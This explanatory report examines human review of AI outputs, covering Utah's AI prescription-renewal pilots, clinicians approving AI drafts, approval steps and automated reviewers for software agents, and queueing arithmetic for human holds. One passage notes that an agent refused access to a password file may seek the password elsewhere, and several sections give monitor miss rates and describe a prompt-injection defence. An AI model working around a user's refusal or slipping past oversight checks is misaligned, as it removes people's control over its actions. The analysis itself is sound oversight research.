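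| AI's decision | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew the prescription (720) | 655 | 65, because the doctor wanted more information |
| Pass the request to a doctor (280) | 193 | 87, because the AI was too cautious |

These figures are unusually informative because the Utah doctors reviewed both the renewals the AI flagged and those it didn't. Reviewers who see only flagged cases can count false positives, such as the 87 here, but not the cases the AI should have flagged and didn't. If the 65 renewals the doctors questioned should all have gone to a doctor, the AI caught about 75% of the cases that needed one. Its precision was 69%.

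A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first didn't approve, which raised the share that at least one doctor found appropriate from 91% to 97%. By that measure, the AI caught about 90% of the cases that needed a doctor. But as Fierce Healthcare describes the process, nobody rechecked the renewals that the first doctor approved, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate.

The choice between the two figures could decide whether a system moves to the next stage. Doctronic would fail Nolla's 95% target at 91% and pass it at 97%. Since two doctors review each of Nolla's early prescriptions, the state should settle in advance how to count cases where only one agrees with the AI.

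Utah's officials can reasonably defend the lower figure. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical licensing board, reports that the doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If so, even another doctor might not meet a 95% target. The officials also rated the risk in the disagreements as generally mild.

A more serious problem is that the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites researchers who found no public evidence that the system has access to patients' laboratory results or doctors' notes. Patients taking some of the drugs on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, need regular blood tests. The AI is supposed to ask whether patients have had them, but a patient can truthfully answer yes without knowing that the result was bad. A doctor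 who reads only the same answers would probably make the same mistake as the AI, and the case would count as agreement.

Later figures reported by Nonalgorithmic show that the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests from January to September. Reviewers flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns, and both doctors disagreed with the AI on each one. If all 13 were among those 600, the rate was a little over 2%. Doctronic reports no adverse events, which is consistent with those flags because in the first stage doctors could stop an unsafe renewal before the pharmacy received it. If the AI had been working alone, patients might have taken those medicines.

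### From approving everything to checking a sample

Checking a sample can show that a system has become worse, but it misses most individual mistakes. Suppose Nolla's AI eventually writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and five of them are wrong. A doctor who reads a random 10% has about a 59% chance of seeing none of the five. If a faulty update raises the number of errors to 50, that chance falls below 1%, so the doctor would almost certainly notice a problem. But about 45 of the 50 patients would have wrong prescriptions the doctor hadn't read, and some could have been using them for weeks.

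Once the sample showed a problem, the company would have to go back through the month's other prescriptions. Reviewing every case involving a side effect helps find some affected patients sooner, if they notice and report the side effect.

Critics object to relaxing review at all. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) warned that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The American College of Physicians opposes letting AI approve renewals without a doctor's review at the time, because a renewal request may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. Alan Smith, a family doctor who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, has said that people's medical history or situation has often changed when he sees them after six months.

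In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic pilot only after the agreement was in place. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. They asked the state to suspend the pilot, but the state refused, pointing out that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation. Officials did involve board members in planning Nolla's pilot.

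The critics are right that a renewal can be more than paperwork, but the AI should be compared with what doctors actually do. Doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, according to Doctronic's proposal. If so, an AI that asks every patient about side effects might catch problems that a busy doctor would miss. Neither pilot's published results include an error rate for doctors' ordinary renewals, so they can't show whether the AI or a doctor is safer. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state also lacked robust evidence of benefits after about three months, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages.

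Waiting for approval can also harm patients. Someone who runs out of apixaban, a stroke-prevention drug on Doctronic's list, could be in danger if approval took several days. Doctronic's founders say the whole process almost always takes less than 30 minutes. For drugs like this, it might be safer to let the AI renew a few days' supply immediately and have a doctor review the rest, but the agreement allows only renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days.

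Utah has been slower to relax review than the agreement might suggest. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that Doctronic expected to fully automate renewals soon, but seven months after the launch, doctors were still approving every renewal. The state has also removed one drug from the list and arranged for outsiders to check the company's data.

### When clinicians approve AI drafts

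Clinics that use AI to draft replies to patients normally stay in the first stage, where a clinician has to approve every draft, however good the earlier ones were. Studies of these drafts measure how many errors reviewers miss, which the Utah results don't.

The best evidence comes from the simulated exercise mentioned earlier, reported in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025). Twenty primary care doctors answered patients' messages with the help of AI drafts, and the researchers had put errors in four of the drafts. All but one of the doctors sent at least one reply containing an error. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors and sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged.

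Approval doesn't necessarily save time either. Two older studies tested drafts from earlier models in real clinics. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale and colleagues, 2024) studied 122 doctors in San Diego. Those with access to drafts spent about 22% longer reading messages and wrote replies about 18% longer, with no significant change in the time they took to reply. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia and colleagues, 2024) followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks. The clinicians used the drafts for about a fifth of their replies on average and saved no measurable time, though they reported feeling less burdened.

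Clinicians can save time by reading less carefully, and the reviewers' error rate in Biro's exercise suggests how much that could matter. That rate also weakens the conclusions one can draw from Utah's first stage, because the rule of three assumes that reviewers find every error. If a reviewer misses two-thirds of them, finding no errors in 100 prescriptions provides only as much evidence as finding none in about 33 perfect reviews, and the true prescription error rate could be as high as 9% instead of 3%.

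Nolla's use of two doctors should help. If each missed two-thirds of the errors independently, together they would catch 56%, and the error rate could be about 5%. They may do better, since checking an acne prescription is a narrower task than checking a free-form message. But two doctors looking at the same photos and the same proposed treatment could easily overlook the same problem.

Nolla could measure this by adding some deliberately wrong prescriptions to the doctors' queue during the first stage, when no prescription can reach a patient without a doctor's approval. It could also ask the doctors to choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice. Both methods would take more of the doctors' time, but only for the first 100 patients. The state would then have a much better idea of whether the 101st needs a doctor's approval.

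## Software agents: asking a person before a risky action

A user can decide not to follow a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent, a model that acts through tools such as a database or an email account, can carry out a bad idea itself. Apache Airflow's *Agents with tools* explains that an agent works in a loop, choosing which tools to use and when to stop, instead of answering a single prompt. Its output may therefore be a payment, a deletion or a sent message.

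Holding an agent's action for human review is often easier than holding a chatbot's answer. Someone who gives an agent an hour's work doesn't expect a reply in seconds, and the agent can do most of the work before it reaches a risky step. But that person may be away when the agent asks for approval, or may have approved so many requests that they no longer read them.

### How an approval step works

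Suppose a customer service agent wants to cancel an order. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how developers can make it ask first:

1. The model proposes an action, including the details, such as the order number.
2. A rule determines whether the action needs approval. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, developers can require approval every time the agent uses a tool, or write a function that decides case by case. For example, the function might flag only orders above $500.
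3. If the action needs approval, the software records a request instead of cancelling the order. It also saves the state of the task.
4. The developer's application shows the request to a person.
5. The person approves or rejects it, or the time runs out. The task then resumes from the saved state.

An approval step is synchronous review only if a person makes the decision. OpenAI allows "a person or policy" to decide, and its sample code prints the action's name and then approves it automatically. If a developer copied the sample without adding a question for the user, no person would review the action before it was approved.

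*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a framework from LangChain, a maker of tools for building agents, that also lets the reviewer edit an action. A manager could then reduce a refund from $500 to $50 without making the agent start again.

A rejection can also be ambiguous. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, distinguishes refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. If a user stops an agent from reading a password file, the agent may look for the password somewhere else. The study recommends letting users forbid anything that requires the password.

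### When nobody answers

When no reviewer is available, an approval step that fails closed blocks the action, and one that fails open lets it go ahead. Azure's content filter fails open, since Azure still returns answers when the filter is offline.

OpenAI advises developers to fail closed in sensitive cybersecurity work. Suppose a company authorises a security team to test its network with an agent. Before each sensitive action, software should compare the target, action and date with the written agreement. It should deny anything outside the agreement, such as an attack on another company's server, and pause ambiguous or high-risk actions for a person to review. If the review times out, the action should not run. These checks, which developers have to build themselves, are separate from OpenAI's suspension of accounts for suspected misuse.

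In Apache Airflow, open-source software for running scheduled tasks, developers choose what happens if a reviewer doesn't answer in time. According to Astronomer, a company that offers Airflow as a service, the task continues with a default answer if the developer has set one, and otherwise fails. Apache Airflow's *HITLOperator (Human-in-the-loop)* includes an approval step that waits five minutes and then rejects the request. In one of Astronomer's examples, the software waits five minutes and then selects a bank transfer of 10,000. The example only prints the choice, but a real payment system with the same settings could send the money without any answer from the reviewer.

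Failing closed is usually safer, except when doing nothing causes harm. If an agent requests permission to disconnect a server because a thief is copying customers' records, an automatic rejection lets the theft continue. The developer should choose the default whose mistakes would be easier to repair.

A timeout also doesn't show whether the action is safe, so OpenAI's Codex reports timeouts separately from denials, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. Developers can schedule further attempts to reach a reviewer before a request expires. In an example from Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, an expense request triggers a reminder after four hours and a message to a manager after 24 hours, then times out after seven days.

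### Waiting for hours or months

With Airflow's first review feature for agents, each task kept its worker slot (the capacity to run one task) until the reviewer finished, according to Apache Airflow's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Review For Agentic Operators*. A company with ten slots and ten reviews in progress couldn't run any other tasks.

Apache Airflow's *apache-airflow-providers-common-ai Changelog* (2026) dates the fix to 23 November 2026. The software now pauses the task and frees the slot, but this requires Airflow 3.3 or later, according to Airflow's *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) review for agents*.

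Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, offers "durable" workflows that can save a task awaiting approval for months without keeping an agent running. For code that an agent has written, Cloudflare keeps a log of completed steps. After approval, the code runs again from the beginning, but the system takes the results of earlier steps from the log instead of repeating them. For example, if the agent sent an invoice before the pause, it shouldn't send it again.

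The situation can also change during a long wait for the reviewer's answer. A database that was empty on Monday may contain customers' orders by Friday. Apache Airflow partly guards against this. If a task fails and its retry produces a different output from the one the reviewer wanted changed, Airflow asks the reviewer again. For a deletion, the developer could add a similar check immediately before the action.

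Developers also need to put the review before the risky action. Apache Airflow's review feature shows a person the agent's output, but by then the agent may already have used its tools. If the agent deleted records while writing a sales report, rejecting the report doesn't restore them. To prevent that, a person has to approve the tool use before it happens, which Airflow has supported since October 2026.

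### Reading, editing and deleting

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to fix a fault on the order page. The agent proposes three actions:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Read the page's code | There is nothing to undo | Allow |
| Edit the code | Yes, by restoring the previous version | Allow and log for later review |
| Delete a database called "orders-old" | Only if there is a good backup | Wait for a person |

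Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" that treats the first two actions similarly. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files freely, and it can edit files within the project because developers can review those changes later. Software checks riskier actions, whereas in this example a person does.

The agent has mistaken the database for an old test copy, but the accounts department still uses it. Anthropic lists honest mistakes like this among the reasons agents take dangerous actions. If the developer has gone home, the approval request expires after an hour, and she finds the task unfinished the next morning. If the approval step had let unanswered requests through, the shop might have lost its records.

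The developer can safely review the edit later only if they do so before the shop publishes the new code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that only 20% of the developers it studied logged or audited their agents' actions. A company that relies on later review therefore needs to assign someone to do it.

Reading a file can also cause harm, because the file may contain passwords that the agent could send to someone else. A rule that stops the agent from sending data outside the company would prevent most of that harm without pausing every read for approval.

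Developers also can't always tell from a command's name what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. A useful request would tell the developer, for example, that the command will delete 40,000 orders and that the last backup is three days old.

### How often users approve requests

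Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most requests are for harmless commands, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. A better test is whether users notice a dangerous command. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company, and the testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no real effect.

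Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the commands. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers may have been less careful because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was testing a feature it wanted to promote. But the testers missed so many commands that these problems probably don't explain the whole result. Their miss rate was higher than that of the doctors who approved faulty drafts.

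Many users avoid permission requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

Users can lose files when review of an agent's actions is weak. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. Uninformative approval requests contributed to 31, so a few reports involved both.

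### Replacing requests with automated checks

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans in August 2026. A fast classifier first checks each riskier action and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, a slower check determines whether the user authorised it.

In Anthropic's earlier tests, the fast check alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the slower check reduced this to 0.4%. Together they missed 17% of the dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real work, though the sample contained only 52 such actions. The software usually detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a set of code changes may not want it to overwrite the project's history.

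When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Auto mode therefore relies mainly on an automated check, with a person as the fallback.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged. It graded harm from 0 to 10, where 0 is a fully reversible change to a scratch file and 7 is something like deleting records from a live database. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action graded 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users who choose manual approval may be doing different work.

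OpenAI uses a similar check in Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions from use within the company:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside a sandbox, a restricted environment, without review | 9,280 |
| Would have needed a person's approval under the old system | 720 |
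| Approved by the automated reviewer | 713 |
| Denied by the automated reviewer | 7 |
| Stopped to ask the user | 3 |

For the other four denied actions, the agent found a safer alternative. The sandbox prevented far more interruptions than the automated reviewer did. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* similarly reports that sandboxing reduced permission requests by 84% in the company's own use. When an agent triggers too many routine reviews, OpenAI advises developers to adjust the sandbox first, for example by letting the agent write to one more folder, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve more.

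### Would fewer requests bring back careful review?

If the automated reviewer's decisions in OpenAI's example were right, a person answering all 720 requests would have found about one in a hundred worth refusing. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that people who repeatedly approve requests may do so out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep working, rather than growing trust in the agent.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and argues that asking more often can make the outcome worse. In a hypothetical example, one system asks the user about every dangerous action, but also about so many harmless ones that the user refuses only 10% of the dangerous ones. Another asks about only 80% of the dangerous actions, but it asks so rarely that the user refuses 60% of those. The second system stops 48% of all dangerous actions, compared with 10% for the first.

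Anthropic's experiment supports only part of this argument. Testers did better before they had seen many requests, but even then they missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. Some may have brought the habit of approving from their everyday work, in which case a short session with few requests wouldn't change it.

Better approval requests might help more. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may often reject a plan because they want a different design, not because it is dangerous, but they do seem to read the plans. *From Delegation to Action Approval* proposes testing whether previewing an action's effects leads to better decisions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests adding deliberate friction, detecting low-quality approvals and moving people between tasks. Friction could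 mean making a developer type a database's name before deleting it.

Experienced users often supervise an agent by interrupting it rather than approving each action. Resilient Cyber cites an Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting can work well during a long series of edits, but a user can't interrupt a deletion that takes less than a second.

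The main objection to asking less often is that nobody sees the dangerous actions the software misses. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused six of those, so requiring approval for every command as well would have raised the share caught only from 89% to 89.6%. People might catch more of the 116 if they rarely got requests and could see exactly what each action would destroy. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems. It acknowledged in March that auto mode could be worse for anyone who already checks every action carefully.

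## What a human hold does to response times

A hypothetical chatbot service produces a million answers a day. Software flags 1,000 of them, at the same average rate day and night, and holds each one until a person has reviewed it. A review takes five minutes on average. The same arithmetic applies to an alert, a prescription or an agent's request for approval.

The reviews add up to about 83 hours of work a day. Three reviewers on duty around the clock supply 72 hours, so they would fall further behind every day. Four supply 96 hours, which is more than the work requires, but flagged users would still wait nearly twice as long as they would with five.

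### Utilisation and waiting

Utilisation is the share of reviewers' working time that incoming cases take up. It is 87% with four reviewers and 69% with five.

Users may have to wait even when reviewers have time to spare on average, because flags arrive irregularly. Four reviewers can handle 12 cases in 15 minutes, and an average of 10.4 flags arrive in that time. But sometimes 15 arrive, and the reviewers can't recover the time they spent idle earlier.

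Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposal for controlling software agents, estimates such waits with a standard queue model, M/M/c. The *c* is the number of reviewers, and each M stands for "memoryless". The model makes several assumptions:

- Flags arrive independently of one another, at a constant average rate.
- Review times vary widely. Most are shorter than average, but about one in 20 is more than three times the average.
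- Any reviewer can take any case, and they take cases in order from a single queue.
- Reviewers never take breaks, and users never give up.

The calculation has three steps:

1. Divide the number of flags per hour (41.7) by the number of cases one reviewer finishes per hour (12). The result, *a* = 3.47, is the average number of busy reviewers.
2. Find the probability *P* that every reviewer is busy when a new flag arrives. The Erlang C formula gives *P* = *T* / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ᶜ⁻¹/(*c* − 1)! + *T*), where *T* = *a*ᶜ / (*c*! × (1 − utilisation)). For four reviewers, *T* is 45.9 and the other terms add up to 17.5, so *P* is 72%.
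3. Divide *P* by the reviewers' spare capacity. Four reviewers can finish 48 cases an hour, 6.3 more than arrive, so the mean wait is 0.72 / 6.3 = 0.114 hours, or 6.9 minutes.

The hold also includes the review itself, which adds another five minutes on average.

| Reviewers on duty | Utilisation | Mean wait before review | Mean hold | One hold in 20 lasts longer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Over 100% | Keeps growing | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |
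| 4 | 87% | 6.9 minutes | 11.9 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 5 | 69% | 1.2 minutes | 6.2 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 6 | 58% | 0.3 minutes | 5.3 minutes | 16 minutes |

Adding a fifth reviewer shortens the mean hold considerably, but adding a sixth saves less than a minute. More reviewers can't bring the mean below five minutes, because someone still has to read the case. Keeping five people on duty at all hours takes about 21 employees, each working five eight-hour shifts a week, before allowing for holidays and illness. They would have no cases for almost a third of their working time, because keeping the queue short requires spare capacity.

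Large teams can work at a higher utilisation without long waits. If the service grew tenfold and had 40 reviewers, utilisation would still be 87%, but the mean wait before review would fall from 6.9 minutes to about 17 seconds. This is because with 40 people, someone is usually about to finish. Splitting a team lengthens waits. If each of the original four reviewers handled a different language and a quarter of the flags, the mean wait would rise to 33 minutes.

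Even a large team slows down sharply when it has almost no spare time. In *QUEST*, Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021) used a Facebook simulation to test moving one queue of posts to reviewers in Texas. The reviewers' work rose by only 3%, from 1,601 hours to 1,653, while their available time stayed at 1,660 hours. The average time to finish a case rose from about three minutes to 22.

### Why averages mislead

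With five reviewers, one answer in 1,000 is held, for a mean of 372 seconds, and the rest are not delayed. Averaged over all million answers, the delay is about 0.4 seconds. A manager who saw only that average might not realize how long some users wait.

The 0.4-second delay is an average across all answers, and 999,000 of them are not held at all. The users who receive the other 1,000 wait a mean of over six minutes, which is long enough for many people to give up on a chatbot. Response-time reports often include the 95th or 99th percentile to reveal slow cases, but these wouldn't show the human hold either, because it affects only 0.1% of answers. The company would have to report on flagged answers separately.

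Averages can mislead even within that group. Besanson proposes comparing the mean wait before review with how long the action can still be easily undone. If the wait is longer, human review is too slow, and the company needs more reviewers or a different rule. In one of Besanson's examples, an agent's purchase orders of €50,000 or more wait up to ten minutes for a manager, and software rejects them if no manager responds in that time.

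Suppose the invented service also refused any answer that a person hadn't approved within ten minutes. With five reviewers, about 20% of holds would last longer than that, mostly because some reviews take much longer than five minutes. The service would still easily pass Besanson's test, because the mean wait is only 1.2 minutes. With four reviewers, 46% of holds would exceed the limit. A company that sets a time limit should therefore estimate how many cases will miss it, as well as the mean wait.

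### Bursts, nights and hard cases

Real demand is less regular than the standard model assumes. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found daily and weekly cycles throughout a year of requests to AI models, and *FineServe* (2026) found that requests come in bursts. According to *ServeGen* (2025), bursts are less common when people are chatting than when other software sends requests in batches. All three papers measured requests, not flags. Flags could be more irregular, since one person trying to get round a chatbot's rules may trigger many in a row.

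Suppose a trick for getting round the rules spreads online and causes 60 extra flags at once. Five reviewers can finish 60 cases an hour, but about 42 ordinary flags are still arriving every hour, so the backlog shrinks by only about 18 an hour and takes more than three hours to clear. With four reviewers, clearing it takes more than nine hours.

Delays can be worse at night. Suppose the company has no reviewers from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. and eight on duty for the rest of the day. That provides 128 hours of review a day, more than the 120 from five reviewers around the clock. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for reviewing AI output within a fixed amount of staff time, tracks the backlog by adding new work to what was left over from the last period and subtracting what the reviewers can do.

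By 6 a.m., 333 answers are waiting, which is about 28 hours of work. Someone whose answer was flagged at 10 p.m. has already waited eight hours. Each hour after that brings another 3.5 hours of work, and the reviewers complete eight hours of work, so they catch up shortly after noon. Over the whole day, the mean wait before review is about 2.4 hours, compared with 1.2 minutes with five people always on duty. A company that wants to hold answers at night therefore has to pay people to work at night or let software decide until morning.

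The number of flags can also rise because the software gets worse, which is when a company most needs human review, as Wang and Rachev (2026) point out in *Operating Imperfect AI*. If an update to the invented service caused 20% more flags, the mean wait with five reviewers would triple to 3.7 minutes, and four reviewers could no longer keep up. Based on their model, Wang and Rachev recommend sending more cases to people when the software becomes less reliable, but fewer as the backlog grows. If there are too many cases for the reviewers, no rule can both maintain safety and keep the queue from growing indefinitely.

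Hard cases delay everyone behind them. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a formula for a queue with one server, which here means one reviewer:

Mean wait = *u*/(1 − *u*) × (1 + *v*)/2 × mean review time

Here *u* is utilisation, and *v* is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their mean. Suppose only one person on duty can review answers in Portuguese. She can review 12 answers an hour, and 10.8 arrive, so her utilisation is 90%. The mean review time is five minutes in all three examples below.

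| Review times | *v* | Mean wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| Always exactly five minutes | 0 | 22.5 minutes |
| Varying as in the standard model | 1 | 45 minutes |
| Three minutes for 95% of cases, 43 minutes for the rest | 3.04 | 91 minutes |

Most reviews in the last case are quicker than in the first, yet the wait is four times as long. Replacing the 1 in the formula with a similar measure of how irregular the arrivals are allows for bursts. If arrivals were three times as irregular as the standard model assumes, the 45-minute wait would double.

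A busy team has a strong incentive to rush. If the original four reviewers spent four minutes on each case instead of five, the mean hold would fall from 11.9 minutes to 5.4, but they might miss more of the errors the hold is meant to catch.

Bartolucci and Vivo's model predicts something similar. In one example, a reviewer checks any AI draft that seems to have at least an 11% chance of containing an error. When risky drafts become more common and the queue grows, that threshold rises to 33%, so the reviewer lets through some drafts that would previously have been checked. These are predictions for a reviewer who weighs each check against the delay it causes, not measurements of real reviewers.

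### Putting severe cases first

If the Portuguese-speaking reviewer takes cases in order of arrival, the average wait is 45 minutes under the standard model. In a second scenario, software correctly marks a tenth of the cases as severe, and she always takes those first.

| Order of review | Mean wait, severe cases | Mean wait, other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |
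| Severe first, after finishing the current case | 4.9 minutes | 49.5 minutes |
| Severe first, interrupting the current case | 0.5 minutes | 49.9 minutes |

Each severe case waits 40 minutes less, while the others wait less than five minutes longer. The average wait over all cases is still 45 minutes, because changing the order doesn't reduce the amount of work. Severe cases wait about five minutes in the second row mainly because the reviewer has to finish the case she is reading.

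Interrupting her would save them another four and a half minutes and seems to delay the others very little. But the calculation assumes that she can return to the earlier case without rereading anything, which is unlikely if that case is a long conversation about someone's suicidal thoughts.

Ranking helps most when reviewers are busy. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) reports the same effect for software that moves urgent medical scans to the front of a radiologist's queue. If the Portuguese-speaking reviewer were busy only half the time, cases reviewed in order of arrival would wait five minutes, and ranking would save severe cases less than two and a half minutes.

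The software also has to recognise severe cases. In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) calculated that software that speeds up the diagnosis of some brain conditions can substantially delay the diagnosis of other urgent ones it doesn't look for. A chatbot company could have the same problem if its software put answers about self-harm first but didn't recognise a dangerous dose of a heart medicine. The answer about the medicine would wait 49.5 minutes, longer than if nobody had ranked the queue.

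A company also can't protect everyone from long waits by marking more cases as severe. If the software put half of the Portuguese cases in the severe group, those cases would wait about eight minutes and the rest would wait 82.

Low-ranked cases may never reach a reviewer if more important ones keep arriving. Makhijani and colleagues describe two ways to prevent this. A case's priority can rise as it waits, or the company can reserve a share of reviews, such as 40%, for the less important queue. Both make some severe cases wait longer.

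### How long automated checks take

Software can check far more answers with much shorter delays. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, measured a check for services that reuse old answers when someone asks a similar question. Before the service reuses a doubtful match, a small model judges whether the old answer fits the new question. The average delay this adds is a simple product:

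Added delay per request = share of requests checked × mean time per check

Each check took about 33 milliseconds. On the three test sets, the service would need to check 27% to 58% of requests, adding about 9 to 19 milliseconds per request on average. The model checked whether answers fitted, not whether they were harmful, so a safety check could take longer.

The 0.4 seconds for human review comes from the same formula, with 0.1% of answers multiplied by 372 seconds. By this measure, human review adds only about 20 times as much delay as the slowest of the three automated examples. But a user whose answer gets human review waits more than 11,000 times as long as one whose answer gets the automated check.

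A larger model takes longer, but still much less time than a person. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) tested software that looks for hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI agent. The software allows a request, blocks it or refers it to a person. They ran 5,000 requests through it, with and without an extra review by a language model.

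| | Without model review | With model review |
|---|---|---|
| Median processing time | 12 milliseconds | 34 milliseconds |
| Mean processing time | 12 milliseconds | 834 milliseconds |
| 95th percentile | 32 milliseconds | 3.3 seconds |
| Requests referred to a person | 68.5% | 38.6% |
| Harmless requests refused without a person | 1.5% | 4.7% |

The model reviewed 32.6% of requests and took about 2.5 seconds for each, which accounts for almost all of the 834 milliseconds. The median barely changed because most requests skipped this step. Unlike the human hold, the model's review clearly raises the 95th percentile response time, because it affects a third of requests.

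The model cut the human queue by 44%, entirely by refusing requests that would otherwise have gone to a reviewer. Of the 1,492 requests it removed from the queue, 1,443 were malicious and 49 were harmless. The model would also have allowed 93 requests, but the system's rules kept them all in the queue. The users who sent the 49 harmless requests were therefore refused within seconds instead of waiting for a reviewer who might have approved them.

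The percentages would be very different in an ordinary service, because about 70% of the test requests were malicious. But if a model could cut the invented service's 1,000 daily flags by the same 44%, three reviewers could handle the rest with a mean hold of about seven minutes. The remaining flagged users would wait slightly longer than with five reviewers, but the company would need two fewer people on duty.

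### The queue after delivery

If the invented service delivered its flagged answers immediately and reviewed them afterwards, no user would wait. The reviewers would still have 83 hours of work a day, and with four on duty they would still take an average of 11.9 minutes to reach and finish a case. A harmful answer would be on the user's screen during that time.

The queue for review after delivery is easier to neglect because nobody outside the company can see it. Users soon complain about long waits when a company holds answers. With three reviewers, the backlog would grow by 136 cases a day, and after a week a new flag would wait more than 26 hours. Putting severe cases first would keep them from piling up, but many of the others might never get a review. OpenAI's small safety team, which reportedly can't keep up with disturbing conversations, may have a backlog of this kind.

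Social media companies have studied this problem for longer, because people can see a post while it waits for review. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) measures the harm from waiting by the number of views a harmful post gets. It describes three ways that platforms rank posts: by the probability that a post breaks the rules, by that probability times recent views, or by that probability times predicted future views.

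Their own method sometimes waits briefly to see whether a new post spreads, so that reviewers don't spend time on posts few people will see. In simulations that combined real YouTube view counts with invented probabilities of breaking the rules, the method saved 11% to 20% of reviewers' hours without increasing views of harmful posts.

A private chatbot answer usually has only one reader, so view counts are a poor guide to its danger. It might make more sense to first review conversations in which the user is still asking for help with something harmful, since a quick review could stop the next answer.

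Slow review also delays improvements to the software. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) models a platform that uses reviewers' decisions to train its classifier. The more cases the platform sends to reviewers, the longer it waits for each decision, and the classifier may keep making the same mistakes in the meantime. Some of those mistakes are false positives, which add to the queue.

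Review after delivery makes staffing easier. A company can let less urgent cases wait overnight or keep its reviewers busier, because a delay of a few hours may do little harm. It can't do the same with answers it holds for review, because every delay keeps a user waiting, often one who has done nothing wrong.

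## Which severity levels justify a hold

Holding a flagged output for a person protects someone if the output is harmful and wastes a user's time if it isn't. Whether that is a good trade depends on five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the flagged output is harmful.
- *H* is the average harm a harmful output would do.
- *u* is the share of that harm that a later review couldn't undo.
- *c* is the chance that a reviewer catches a harmful output.
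- *D* is the cost of delaying a harmless output.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a company will have a person review a flagged answer and must choose whether to hold the answer until the review is done or deliver it first. If the answer is harmful and the reviewer misses it, the full harm *H* happens either way. If the reviewer catches it, review before delivery prevents all the harm, while review after delivery leaves *u*·*H*. Holding a harmful answer therefore prevents *c*·*u*·*H* of harm on average, where *c* is the probability that the reviewer catches it. Holding a harmless answer costs *D*. Reviewers' wages don't affect the choice because the company pays them in both cases.

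The company should hold the answer when

*p*·*c*·*u*·*H* > (1 − *p*)·*D*

Solving for *p* gives the threshold above which a hold is worthwhile:

*p*\* = *D* / (*D* + *c*·*u*·*H*)

The examples below use the harm caused by one delay as the unit of harm, so *D* = 1. They also assume that reviewers catch 80% of harmful answers.

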